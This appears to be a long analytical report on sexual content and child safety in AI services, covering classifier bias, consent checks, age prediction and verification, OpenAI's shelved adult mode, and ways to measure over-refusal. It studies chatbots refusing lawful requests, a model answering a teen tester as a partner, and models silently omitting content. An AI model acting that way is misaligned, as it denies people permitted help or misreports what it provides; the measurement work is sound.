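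The tool missed abuse images tagged as showing Black children two and a half to four times as often as those tagged as showing children of other racial groups. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool flagged about 61.3% of the images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups.

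Rodriguez and colleagues note that this gap will affect real children only if the test images resemble real cases, and that American racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. They also credit OpenAI for publishing the figures, since other developers of such classifiers publish nothing comparable and could be doing worse. OpenAI could lower the threshold to catch more of the missed images, but it would then wrongly flag more pictures of people of every race. Setting a different threshold for each race would require software to guess a child's race. Better training data is a more promising remedy, though OpenAI depends on other organisations to supply it.

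### Checking likeness and consent

To tell the performer's request from the man's, an image service would have to establish who is in the photograph and whether that person agrees. It could first check whether an upload shows a real person and, if so, ask the user for a live video of their face to compare with the photograph. If the faces match, the user is probably the person in the picture, and the service could allow the edit.

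Such a check would stop most people from editing a colleague's photograph to make them appear nude, but it has several problems. Face matching makes mistakes, particularly with close relatives. A photograph may show two people, only one of whom is present to agree. Someone who agrees to an edit has not necessarily agreed to its publication. The service would also hold a record linking a person's face and account to nude photographs, and sex workers who fear exposure or arrest have good reason not to give anyone such a record.

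A simpler method is to refuse sexual requests that name anyone on a list of public figures, such as actresses and politicians, but the list won't include a user's coworker. Fontana and colleagues found that software also can't reliably tell private individuals from public figures.

Another option is to refuse all sexual edits to photographs of real people. The service would then need to recognise only that a person is real, not who they are or what they have agreed to. The performer would lose a useful tool, although she could still retouch her pictures in ordinary photo-editing software. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a general-purpose service because it avoids collecting images of everyone's face. A specialist service whose performers have already proved their identity could let them make sexual edits to their own photographs.

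This broad rule is still much narrower than a ban on sexual content because it covers only images of real people. It does not affect the novelist, the patient or a drawing of an imaginary couple.

### Signals from conversations and accounts

Some abuse is visible only across several messages, each of which could be harmless by itself. An adult grooming a child may begin with compliments, then ask about the child's parents, and later suggest keeping the conversation secret. *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a hackathon where the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, had engineers work on this problem. They combined a fast classifier from OpenAI with the company's gpt-oss-safeguard, a slower model that takes a written policy as input.

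A fast classifier can screen everything and pass only the doubtful cases to a slower model. If it passes on 2% of a million conversations, the slower model checks 20,000. This makes the cost manageable, but the slower model never receives the abuse that the fast one misses.

Context can also clear people of suspicion. If the survivor has already explained that she is preparing a court statement, the graphic paragraph that follows makes sense. A novelist may have established in chapter one that the characters are in their thirties. A system that examines only the latest message would miss both facts. However, a dishonest user can invent such context just as easily, so it deserves less weight where a mistake would do more harm.

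Patterns across an account can provide more evidence. The Grok study showed that a few persistent users can cause much of the abuse, and a service that tracks repeated attempts can act against them without changing its rules for anyone else. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* advises business customers to attach a stable, anonymised code to each of their users. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one person, so a whole organisation is less likely to lose access because of one abuser. Without such codes, OpenAI, much like Craigslist in 2018, would have little choice but to tolerate the abuse or cut off everyone.

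Repeated attempts are ambiguous evidence, though, because a patient may also reword her question after being wrongly refused. Long-term tracking requires keeping records of what people ask about sex, which could discourage them from asking.

The penalty determines how much harm a mistake does. Runway, which makes video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it will permanently ban anyone who violates its rule against sexual content involving children. OpenAI's penalties for ChatGPT users are more gradual. Newsroom America reports that when someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT now shows a warning and points to sources of help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

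A one-day pause is much easier to recover from than a permanent ban. But if the system misclassified an abuse survivor's statement as an attempt to find abuse material, she could lose her draft along with the conversation. Letting users download their own writing before deletion would create a loophole, so a quick appeal to a human reviewer may be a better safeguard.

### Keeping adult content out of image models

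The best argument for a broad restriction is that image models can combine things that appear only separately in their training data. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse. In the same way, a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce CSAM, even if its developer removed every abuse image from the training data.

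Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, addressed this risk in its Safety by Design principles, which it published with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the signatories. Under the principles, developers should keep CSAM out of their training data and address the risk of training a model on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content, which in practice means separating the two. A general-purpose image generator must be able to draw children for birthday cards and school posters, so its developer will normally leave out the adult content.

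This protection has a big advantage over refusals and filters, because a user who tricks a model into ignoring its rules can still get only what the model is able to draw. It also survives, at least partly, when a developer releases the model's parameters and other people remove the filters. It helps the man's colleague too, since a model that has learned little about naked bodies will be bad at adding one to her photograph.

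The protection is incomplete, because someone with a copy of the model can train it further on pornography, and a developer may fail to remove all the nudity from billions of training images. Removing nudity also affects lawful users. A model trained without it may struggle with a life drawing or a medical illustration of breast surgery, and changing the written policy cannot give it that ability. A company that wanted to offer adult images could train a separate model without any pictures of children, but that is expensive, and the model might still be able to make adults look very young.

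The case for broad refusals is strong for images but much weaker for text. The signatories' commitment on mixing the two kinds of material covers image, video and audio models but, with good reason, not text models.

Nobody could separate material about children from material about sex in a language model's training data, because both subjects appear throughout ordinary writing, including court reports, medical advice, news and novels. A model trained without one subject or the other would be nearly useless. It would also be worse at preventing abuse, because it couldn't explain the warning signs of grooming to a parent, help a survivor, or serve as a classifier to detect sexual content involving children.

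Realistic images also cause harms that written stories don't. They can show an actual child's face, and investigators may waste time looking for a child who doesn't exist. Text that sexualises children can still strengthen an abuser's interest or help with grooming, which is a good reason to refuse it. The model can already write such text, so the developer has to prevent it through training and filters, whether or not the developer also allows adult fiction.

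A weaker version of the argument is that a language model trained to write explicit scenes about adults could become less reliable at refusing when a user gradually makes a character younger. This is plausible, especially in long role-play, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of it. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model, one with adult erotica and one without, and comparing how often each refuses as a character is made younger. If the two copies refused equally often, this argument would not justify turning the novelist away.

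## Age checks and ChatGPT's shelved adult mode

The decision table for sexual requests assumed that the user is an adult, but AI companies often don't know whether that is true. Age assurance means any method of finding out, from checking identity documents to predicting age from behaviour. OpenAI planned to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica once it could tell them apart from minors, then put the plan on hold. Its reasons matter here because a company with a weak age check may refuse sexual requests from everyone to protect children.

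### From the promise to the halt

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults starting that December. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman answered critics by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

The announcement surprised Altman's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing and AI. When the company briefed the council in January 2026, its members unanimously objected. They thought that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, warned of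 a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it meant to go ahead.

OpenAI delayed the launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March but said it was still coming. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that on 26 March the company said the plan was on hold indefinitely. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, found that there was still no launch date in September, and nothing seems to have changed by early December. The novelist therefore still gets only partial help with a love scene, even if she can prove her age.

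### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI says it wants long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides on adult mode. The other reasons for shelving it come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, so it is hard to know how much each reason mattered.

Concern about access by minors is the best-documented reason OpenAI shelved adult mode, but it can't be the only one, because OpenAI already had a stricter age check available. Since January 2026, adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors have been able to prove their age to Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI could have required the same proof from anyone who wanted erotica. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), it planned to rely on predicted ages instead, perhaps because many adults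 would refuse to show a document.

Even a perfect age check wouldn't remove the worry about emotional dependence. OpenAI's staff also expected compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and harm to users' real relationships. But users can become attached to a chatbot that doesn't write erotica. When OpenAI replaced its older model GPT-4o in 2025, some users complained of losing friendships and romances with it, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it. The concern is also mainly about a companion that talks to someone sexually for months, so it gives much less reason to refuse a novelist who wants one scene.

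Abusive content may have been the most serious problem. The Next Web reports that models trained on datasets that included sexual content also wrote illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which engineers struggled to filter out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also had trouble allowing erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenes and child sexual abuse. These reports are the nearest thing to public evidence that training a model on erotica could weaken its other refusals. However, they give no figures and don't say whether the models produced these scenes unprompted or only when testers asked for them. They also describe only what the models wrote, so they are not evidence of illegal material in the training data.

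Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests this may have been the decisive objection. That is a guess, but it fits the earlier account of over-removal, in which companies with only a sideline in sexual content drop it first. Altman, however, had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

OpenAI was also cutting other projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, it announced the end of Sora, its video generator, in the same week and planned to concentrate on work tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. Adult mode might well have lost its staff that month even if nobody had objected to the content. Commercial priorities probably explain the timing better than the problems with minors and dependence, which the company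 had known about since at least January.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

ChatGPT asks for a date of birth at signup, but users can enter a false one. On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether an account's user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's signals, including how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about.

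OpenAI hasn't explained how the model weighs these signals. A new account used heavily after school for algebra homework would presumably look like a minor's, even if it belonged to a maths teacher. If the evidence is incomplete or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the version for minors, which limits several kinds of content, including sexual, romantic and violent role-play. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave, and it can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may lose it.

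An adult wrongly classified as a minor can appeal by selecting "Verify age" in the account settings and following Persona's instructions. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting the user's age.

In January OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always" have a quick way to verify their age. According to its current help page, however, adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but in other situations verification isn't available to every account. A bug in the mobile app also shows the option to people who can't use it.

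### What a 12% error rate means

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. If about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, as the same report says, that comes to

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

minors with access to whatever ChatGPT allows adults. The calculation applies one measurement to every minor, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. It also counts those who could have reached adult mode, many of whom would never have asked for erotica.

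The Financial Times gave an error rate of about 10%, which The Next Web takes to mean one in ten users. That would be 100 million out of a billion users, most of them adults, whereas one in ten minors is about 10 million people.

If the model scores each account on how likely its user is to be under 18, OpenAI can lower the score at which it restricts an account. It would then miss fewer minors but restrict more adults. The table illustrates this for a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors.

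| Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors | Minors missed | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | 12 million | 45 million |
| 5% | 12% | 5 million | 108 million |
| 1% | 31% | 1 million | 280 million |

Only the 12% and the 100 million minors come from the reports. The 5% of adults in the first row is an assumption, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the real figure. The other percentages follow from it if the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

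Moving from the first row to the second protects 7 million more minors and restricts 63 million more adults, or nine adults for each minor. Moving from the second to the third restricts 43 more adults for each additional minor protected. Adults outnumber minors, and each further reduction in the threshold restricts a larger share of adults.

That could still be the right choice, because one kind of error is easier to correct than the other. An adult in the restricted version will probably notice and can appeal, whereas a 15-year-old in the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. A low threshold makes sense if appeals are quick and safe for the adults who need them. But for adults who feel that verifying their age would invade their privacy, a mistaken prediction has much the same effect as a refusal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults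 who were placed in the version for teenagers and felt this way.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the tests of it

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI turned its restrictions for minors into a named product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the product applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It adds study tools and more controls for parents. Besides blocking sexual role-play, it is also meant to keep the model from using romantic language or encouraging emotional dependence.

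Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, largely because of how ChatGPT handled mental health crises. After the launch, for example, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in only 23% of the replies that psychiatrists thought should include a crisis resource, down from 33%.

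The safeguards against sexual content worked much better. On accounts registered to teenagers, ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt before and after the launch. It was less consistent when testers hinted at a relationship, and when one asked "Are you cheating on me?" it answered as a partner would. The overall rating is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT gives sexual content to users registered as teenagers.

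OpenAI's results were much worse for teenagers who lie about their age. Testers registered several accounts to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 conversations, on topics like starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT took that age into account in its replies but never moved the accounts into the teen version or asked for proof of age.

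If the system missed only 12% of minors, and each account were an independent trial, it would miss three in a row about once in 600 attempts. The real error rate for users like these may therefore be far above 12%, but the accounts weren't independent. They had little history, and the testers may not have used them as a child would. OpenAI's model might also need more than a week of evidence. That delay would still be a problem if adult mode existed, because a teenager could open a new account and use it for several days before the system flagged it.

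ChatGPT could improve its age checks by at least asking users who write "I'm 13" to verify their age. That statement is much stronger evidence than the times of day when an account is active. Some adults would be asked by mistake, such as a novelist writing in a child's voice, but they could appeal.

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to go further and treat everyone who isn't a verified adult as a minor. Writing for the organisation in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) says ChatGPT should be limited to adults until its protections work. Either policy would apply to far more teenagers but would require hundreds of millions of adults to prove their age.

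### Documents, selfies and tokens

A government document is the most accurate of the common age checks because it gives an actual date of birth. Because a teenager can borrow a parent's licence, Persona compares the photo on the document with a live selfie. That comparison may fail for a trans woman whose licence photo predates her transition, and people without a valid document can't use this check at all.

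Estimating age from a selfie alone means users don't have to show a document, but it works poorly near the age limit because 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds look much alike. A service can reduce the risk of error by asking anyone who looks under 25 for a document, though many young adults would then have to show one. Predicting age from behaviour requires nothing extra from users, but the company has to analyse how everyone uses the service, not only people who want adult content.

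With a third-party token, a separate company checks the user's age once and issues a digital credential that shows only that the holder is over 18. The chatbot company accepts the credential without learning the user's name or date of birth. In a more private version, the issuer also can't tell where the user presents it. An adult can still lend a token to a teenager, and the user has to trust the issuer.

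OpenAI's arrangement with Persona offers part of this protection. OpenAI never receives the selfie or document, and Persona deletes them within seven days. But OpenAI does receive and store a date of birth or an estimated age, and it may also hold the user's name, payment details and conversations. The identity check adds little risk for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals. But if a confirmed link between a user's identity and conversations leaked, or a court ordered OpenAI to hand it over, it could be dangerous for a sex worker who describes illegal work or a gay man whose family would throw him out.

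The purpose of an age check also affects what it reveals. If people verify only to unlock erotica, a record of the check shows that they wanted erotica, whereas a check done to correct a mistaken age prediction shows only that they are adults. An adult mode would therefore be safer for these users if verification had several ordinary purposes or used tokens.

Smaller companies may be less careful with such data. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) notes that Character.AI said it might share users' data with advertising partners, and warns that new age-check laws could give companies like it more data to sell. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, says age assurance should be as unintrusive as possible. A document check for every ChatGPT user would be hard to reconcile with that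 advice if a less intrusive method worked nearly as well.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on Texas

In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that their visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with a government document or certain transaction records. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, argued that these checks deter adults from material they have a constitutional right to see.

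The court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and may ask for proof of age to do so. Because the majority saw the burden on adults as incidental, it applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

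In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued for strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method could protect children as well. She pointed out that adults who pass the check give a website information about their identity and viewing habits without knowing where it might end up. For the people most at risk from exposure, hers is the more realistic account of the burden an age check imposes.

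ChatGPT probably falls outside the Texas law, since much less than a third of what it writes is sexual. The ruling matters for an adult mode because it lets states require age checks for some sexual material while leaving adults who pass them free to see it. That approach doesn't require a company to refuse verified adults. The court didn't decide whether a state could require identification before a chatbot answers the patient's question about painful sex, which isn't obscene for anyone.

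### Caution or a broad refusal

OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode looks justified given the product it was about to launch. ChatGPT had tens of millions of young users and an age check that missed many of them. The models sometimes wrote scenes that the company could not reliably filter, and its advisers had unanimously objected. Later tests by Common Sense Media further support the decision, since they suggest that a teenager could have reached adult mode by entering a false date of birth. Adults did not lose a feature they already had, as Replika's users did, and they could still write or read erotica elsewhere.

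The same decision looks like over-refusal to a novelist who is willing to verify her age. OpenAI can already confirm that she is an adult, so the risk of misjudging other users' ages doesn't justify refusing her. Her explicit scene involves no real person, and she isn't looking for a companion. A company that considered only its own revenue and reputation would ignore her loss, much as Craigslist did with its massage therapists. No law forced OpenAI to refuse her, and competitors such as xAI had already released sexualised companions.

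The argument for caution is stronger for sexual conversation with ChatGPT than for explicit fiction. Age verification could deal with most of the risk to minors from both, but it does nothing about dependence, which is mainly a risk of sexual conversation. Abusive scenes are hard to filter out of either, and this is the one good reason for delaying explicit fiction. OpenAI could publish how often its test models produced such scenes, and whether they did so unprompted. If the rate were low, the company could begin by allowing explicit fiction for verified adults, but not sexual conversation.

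## How to measure the cost of over-refusal

If OpenAI published how often its adult mode produced abusive scenes in testing, outsiders would know the rate of one kind of error. To judge whether the company should keep refusing the novelist, they would also need to know how many lawful requests it refuses and how much those refusals harm people.

### Two error rates

Each kind of error has its own rate:

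*false refusal rate* = *lawful requests refused* / *all lawful requests*

*missed abuse rate* = *abusive requests fulfilled* / *all abusive requests*

A developer should calculate the first rate twice, once for requests its policy allows and once for all lawful requests, because the policy may ban some lawful content. Anthropic's policy, for example, bans explicit fiction.

Neither the rate of missed abuse nor the rate of false refusals is enough to judge a chatbot on its own, because a chatbot can bring the first to zero by refusing everything and the second to zero by answering everything. Combining them into one accuracy score doesn't solve the problem, because abuse is usually rare. If 1% of requests are abusive, a chatbot that answers everything is 99% accurate.

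Data from real services rarely include both rates. Fontana and colleagues found that Grok fulfilled an abusive request in about 3% of the public conversations in which it made an image. This is not a missed abuse rate, because the study left out abusive requests that Grok refused outright, which produced no image.

### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests on sexual topics, and 1% of them are abusive. Rule A stops 99% of the abuse and refuses 20% of the lawful requests. Rule B stops 97% of the abuse and refuses 4% of the lawful requests.

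| | Rule A | Rule B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests stopped (of 10,000) | 9,900 | 9,700 | 200 |
| Abusive requests missed | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Lawful requests refused (of 990,000) | 198,000 | 39,600 | 158,400 |

Rule A stops 200 more abusive requests but refuses 158,400 more lawful ones, or 792 for each extra abusive request it stops. It is the better rule only if missing one abusive request does more harm than refusing 792 lawful ones.

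Stopping the first abusive requests requires far fewer false refusals than stopping the last ones. Compared with having no rule, rule B refuses about four lawful requests for each abusive one it stops. Rule A's average of 20 can look tolerable even though the rule refuses 792 lawful requests for each of the last 200 abusive ones it stops. A company choosing between the two rules should therefore look at how many more lawful requests the stricter rule refuses for each additional abusive one it stops, rather than at the average.

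The result also depends on how common abuse is:

*break-even ratio* = (*difference in false refusal rates* × *lawful share*) / (*difference in missed abuse rates* × *abusive share*)

With the same two rules, the ratio is 7,992 if 0.1% of requests are abusive and 259 if 3% are. A strict rule is therefore easier to justify for an image editor on a social network, where many people may try to make fake nude images of strangers, than for a chatbot that mostly answers health questions.

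### Who should set the ratio

The harm from 792 false refusals depends on what happens to the people refused. If each of them rewords the request and gets an answer ten seconds later, they lose a little over two hours in total, which almost anyone would accept to prevent one abusive image. If ten of them are patients who give up and leave a treatable condition untreated, the harm is much greater.

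A company shouldn't decide alone how to balance missed abuse against false refusals, because victims and refused users bear most of the harm. A legislature or regulator could limit missed abuse where the victims are real people, and require companies to publish their false refusal rates and explain the balance they chose. Victims of image abuse, patients, survivors and writers should all have a say in those limits.

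Rule A misses 1% of the abuse, and a service can be sure of missing none only by refusing everything. Anyone who accepts that the service may operate has therefore accepted some risk, even if they reject this kind of trade for CSAM. Many people would reject it because they believe a child's abuse is a wrong that no number of novelists whose requests are refused can outweigh.

In a more workable version of this view, the developer first identifies the rules that miss the least CSAM, then chooses from among them the one with the fewest false refusals. This would justify a very strict filter on sexual images of people who look young, but not refusing the patient's question about painful sex, because refusing her prevents no CSAM.

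A single ratio for all sexual requests is too crude, because the 200 extra cases in the example could be sexual images of children, fake nudes of adults, or unkind stories about a politician. A developer should make a separate table for each kind of abuse, and count only the lawful requests that the rule against that abuse affects.

### How common sexual requests are

The million requests and the 1% are invented. To do the calculation for a real service, we would need the number of sexual requests and the share that are abusive, and companies publish neither.

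The best public data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between OpenAI's models and volunteers who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a model to label 573,453 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The model classified 57,724 (10%) as sexually explicit, and about nine in ten of those were fiction.

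The true share was probably a little higher. Gupta and colleagues read 300 conversations themselves and found that 84% of the model's "explicit" labels were right, but that the model had detected only 69% of the explicit conversations. Correcting for both errors gives about 70,000 conversations, or 12%. This correction is rough because a sample of 300 would contain only a few dozen explicit conversations.

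People also disagree about what counts as explicit. The three researchers' agreement on this label was 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), another study of WildChat, used a category that included body humour as well as sexual and fetish content. Two studies of the same conversations could therefore report different shares of explicit content without either making a mistake.

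WildChat's users were not typical ChatGPT users. They needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to write things anonymously. Among people who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the conversations, and one person started nearly the same story thousands of times. Counting only one conversation per user cuts the share of fiction from 34% to 7.1%. If explicit material shrank in proportion, it would make up about 2% of conversations instead of 10%.

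Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) gives a far lower figure. In a sample of about 4.5 million conversations, fewer than 0.1% involved romantic or sexual role-play. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because Anthropic had removed requests for stories and ignored role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. Anthropic also says that the figure reflects Claude's training to discourage such conversations. A user who leaves after Claude refuses the first message isn't counted, so a strict rule makes the demand for sexual content look small, and the company could wrongly conclude that the rule affects hardly anyone.

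Demand looks much larger where models refuse less. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach models from many companies. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the text that open-weight models processed, and 15.4% of role-play text across all models was tagged as adult. If that share also held for the open-weight models, about 8% of their text would be adult role-play. These figures measure the amount of text, not the number of requests, so one long role-play counts for more than hundreds of short health questions.

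Counting public posts is a poor substitute for usage data. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that, in Reddit communities about AI companions, sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with a chatbot. Some of these forums ban explicit material, and many people would discuss a companion's personality with strangers but not their sex life.

OpenAI has the data to do better. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly, but its classifier's list of topics has no sexual category. The patient's question would probably count as health or self-care, and the novelist's scene as fiction. The list gives "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" as an example of games and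 role-play. Gupta and colleagues suspected that companies were folding erotic conversations into broader categories, and the list suggests that OpenAI does this.

None of these sources separates lawful sexual requests from abusive ones, so the 1% in the example is a guess, and any real calculation should use several values.

### Warnings, cuts and evasive answers

Counting only refusals misses incomplete or misleading replies. A better test would sort replies into full answers, full answers with an unnecessary warning, partial or altered answers, and refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) already counts partial refusals as a separate category.

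For some tasks, a tester can count exactly how much the model leaves out. If a survivor's draft statement contains 20 facts about the assault and the model's version keeps 14, it has lost 30% of them, however sympathetic the reply sounds. For the patient's question, doctors could list in advance the points a useful answer must include, such as which symptoms need urgent care.

Warnings should be counted separately because most do little harm. Telling the patient to see a doctor if the pain continues is good advice, but reminding her that sexual topics are sensitive tells her nothing and may make her feel that she shouldn't have asked.

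Researchers usually need another model to sort thousands of replies, and these judge models make mistakes. In the Grok study, the judge flagged 2,643 conversations as abuse that Grok had carried out, but human reviewers confirmed only 1,526, so more than 40% of the flags were wrong. Another 1,436 conversations were missing from the analysis because their images were no longer available. X or the users may have deleted some of those images because they were abusive.

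Even a good judge can badly distort a low refusal rate. Suppose that a chatbot refuses 4% of lawful requests, and the judge recognises 95% of refusals but mistakes 3% of ordinary answers for refusals. It will report

0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 6.7%.

If people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, researchers can correct for this. Let *s* be the share of real refusals that the judge recognises and *f* the share of real answers that it wrongly calls refusals. Then

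*corrected rate* = (*reported rate* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

which brings the 6.7% back to 4%. The correction works only if the human sample resembles the rest of the data. A judge checked on questions about drugs may do worse on erotic fiction.

### Differences between groups

To test whether a chatbot refuses some groups more than others, researchers can send it pairs of prompts that differ only in one identity term. For example, they can pair "How can two women have safer sex?" with "How can a man and a woman have safer sex?" If the chatbot refuses prompts about one group more often across many such pairs, the identity term is the likely cause.

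*Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) used this approach with short sexual phrases. ChatGPT-4o refused a phrase about licking a male nipple in four of 30 trials and the same phrase about a female nipple in 28 of 30, seven times as often.

A ratio from so few trials needs a confidence interval. If the model refused *a* of *n* prompts about one group and *b* of *m* prompts about another, and *R* is the ratio of the two refusal rates, the approximate 95% interval for the logarithm of *R* is

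ln *R* ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*).

For the nipple phrases, the interval for *R* runs from 2.8 to 17.5, so the difference is real but its size is very uncertain. The test also covers only one pair of phrases on a model from 2024, and 30 repetitions of one phrase are weak evidence of how the model treats women in general. A broader test would need hundreds of different phrases.

A ratio of refusal rates can also hide a difference. In the same study, the model accepted a blunt phrase about sex with a man in seven of 30 trials and the same phrase about a woman in none. The ratio of refusals is only 1.3, which doesn't show that the model refused one version every time. Researchers should publish both rates alongside the ratio.

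Researchers need many prompts to detect small differences in refusal rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot refuses 6% of requests about one group and 4% about another, they would need about 1,900 separate prompts for each group. Using matched pairs can reduce that number. Tests should also vary the model, the task and the wording, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that all three affect false refusals and warned that results can mislead when researchers don't report them.

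The prompts must also be lawful requests. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias* compared refusal rates for harmful prompts, such as a request for a joke mocking a particular group. A low refusal rate on those prompts means the group is less protected from abuse, while a low rate on questions about safer sex means better access to information. The study also found that refusal patterns for combinations of two identities differed from those for either identity alone. A chatbot could therefore treat gay users and Muslim users fairly on average and still refuse more questions about being both gay and Muslim.

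Testing in English alone can miss large differences between languages. In February 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot refused to repeat a passage about Taiwan in English, Chinese, French and Spanish but repeated it in Russian, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Translating one set of prompts into several languages keeps the comparison fair, but a native speaker may not ask the translated question.

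The alternative is to collect real questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) did this in Nepali and kept 14,132 queries for analysis. Of the 10,535 conversations people opened, 1,785 ended right after the person gave some demographic details. Their reasons are unknown, but some may have worried about identifying themselves before asking about sex, so a study of refusals should ask for such details last.

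### The 2025 longitudinal audit

Most tests of chatbots are run only once, so they miss any changes the developer later makes to the model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks to catch these changes.

The researchers took 421 topics, most of them from the list that the Pew Research Center uses for its opinion surveys, and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They used the same version of each page throughout, so that any change in the results would come from the models. They sent each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me", and searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't repeat". They also ran the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter, and tested DeepSeek in Chinese as well as English.

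In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But most of this drop may have nothing to do with sensitive subjects. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the page as a reason, compared with 5% of GPT-5's, and without those, both models refused a little over 1%. Some of the refusals that cited length may have had another cause, since GPT-4.1 rejected a long page on the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

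The audit's most useful finding was that GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20% in the first week of September 2025, a change OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 30% shortly afterwards. GPT-5's 20% came from only two pages, so it could have been chance. The researchers therefore sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, with evasive replies in the other 12. It never refused the comparison page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed the original test. A single attempt can therefore give a badly misleading result for a borderline page.

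Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion pills that same week. The researchers mention this as a possible explanation but have no evidence that it influenced OpenAI, and an ordinary model update could have had the same effect.

The audit also had trouble counting refusals. GPT-5 words its refusals so differently from GPT-4.1 that the researchers had to build a nearly new list of phrases to detect them. They left evasive replies out of the refusal rates because finding them meant reading hundreds of candidates by hand. If a new model silently omits content instead of openly refusing, its measured refusal rate will fall even though users get no more of what they asked for.

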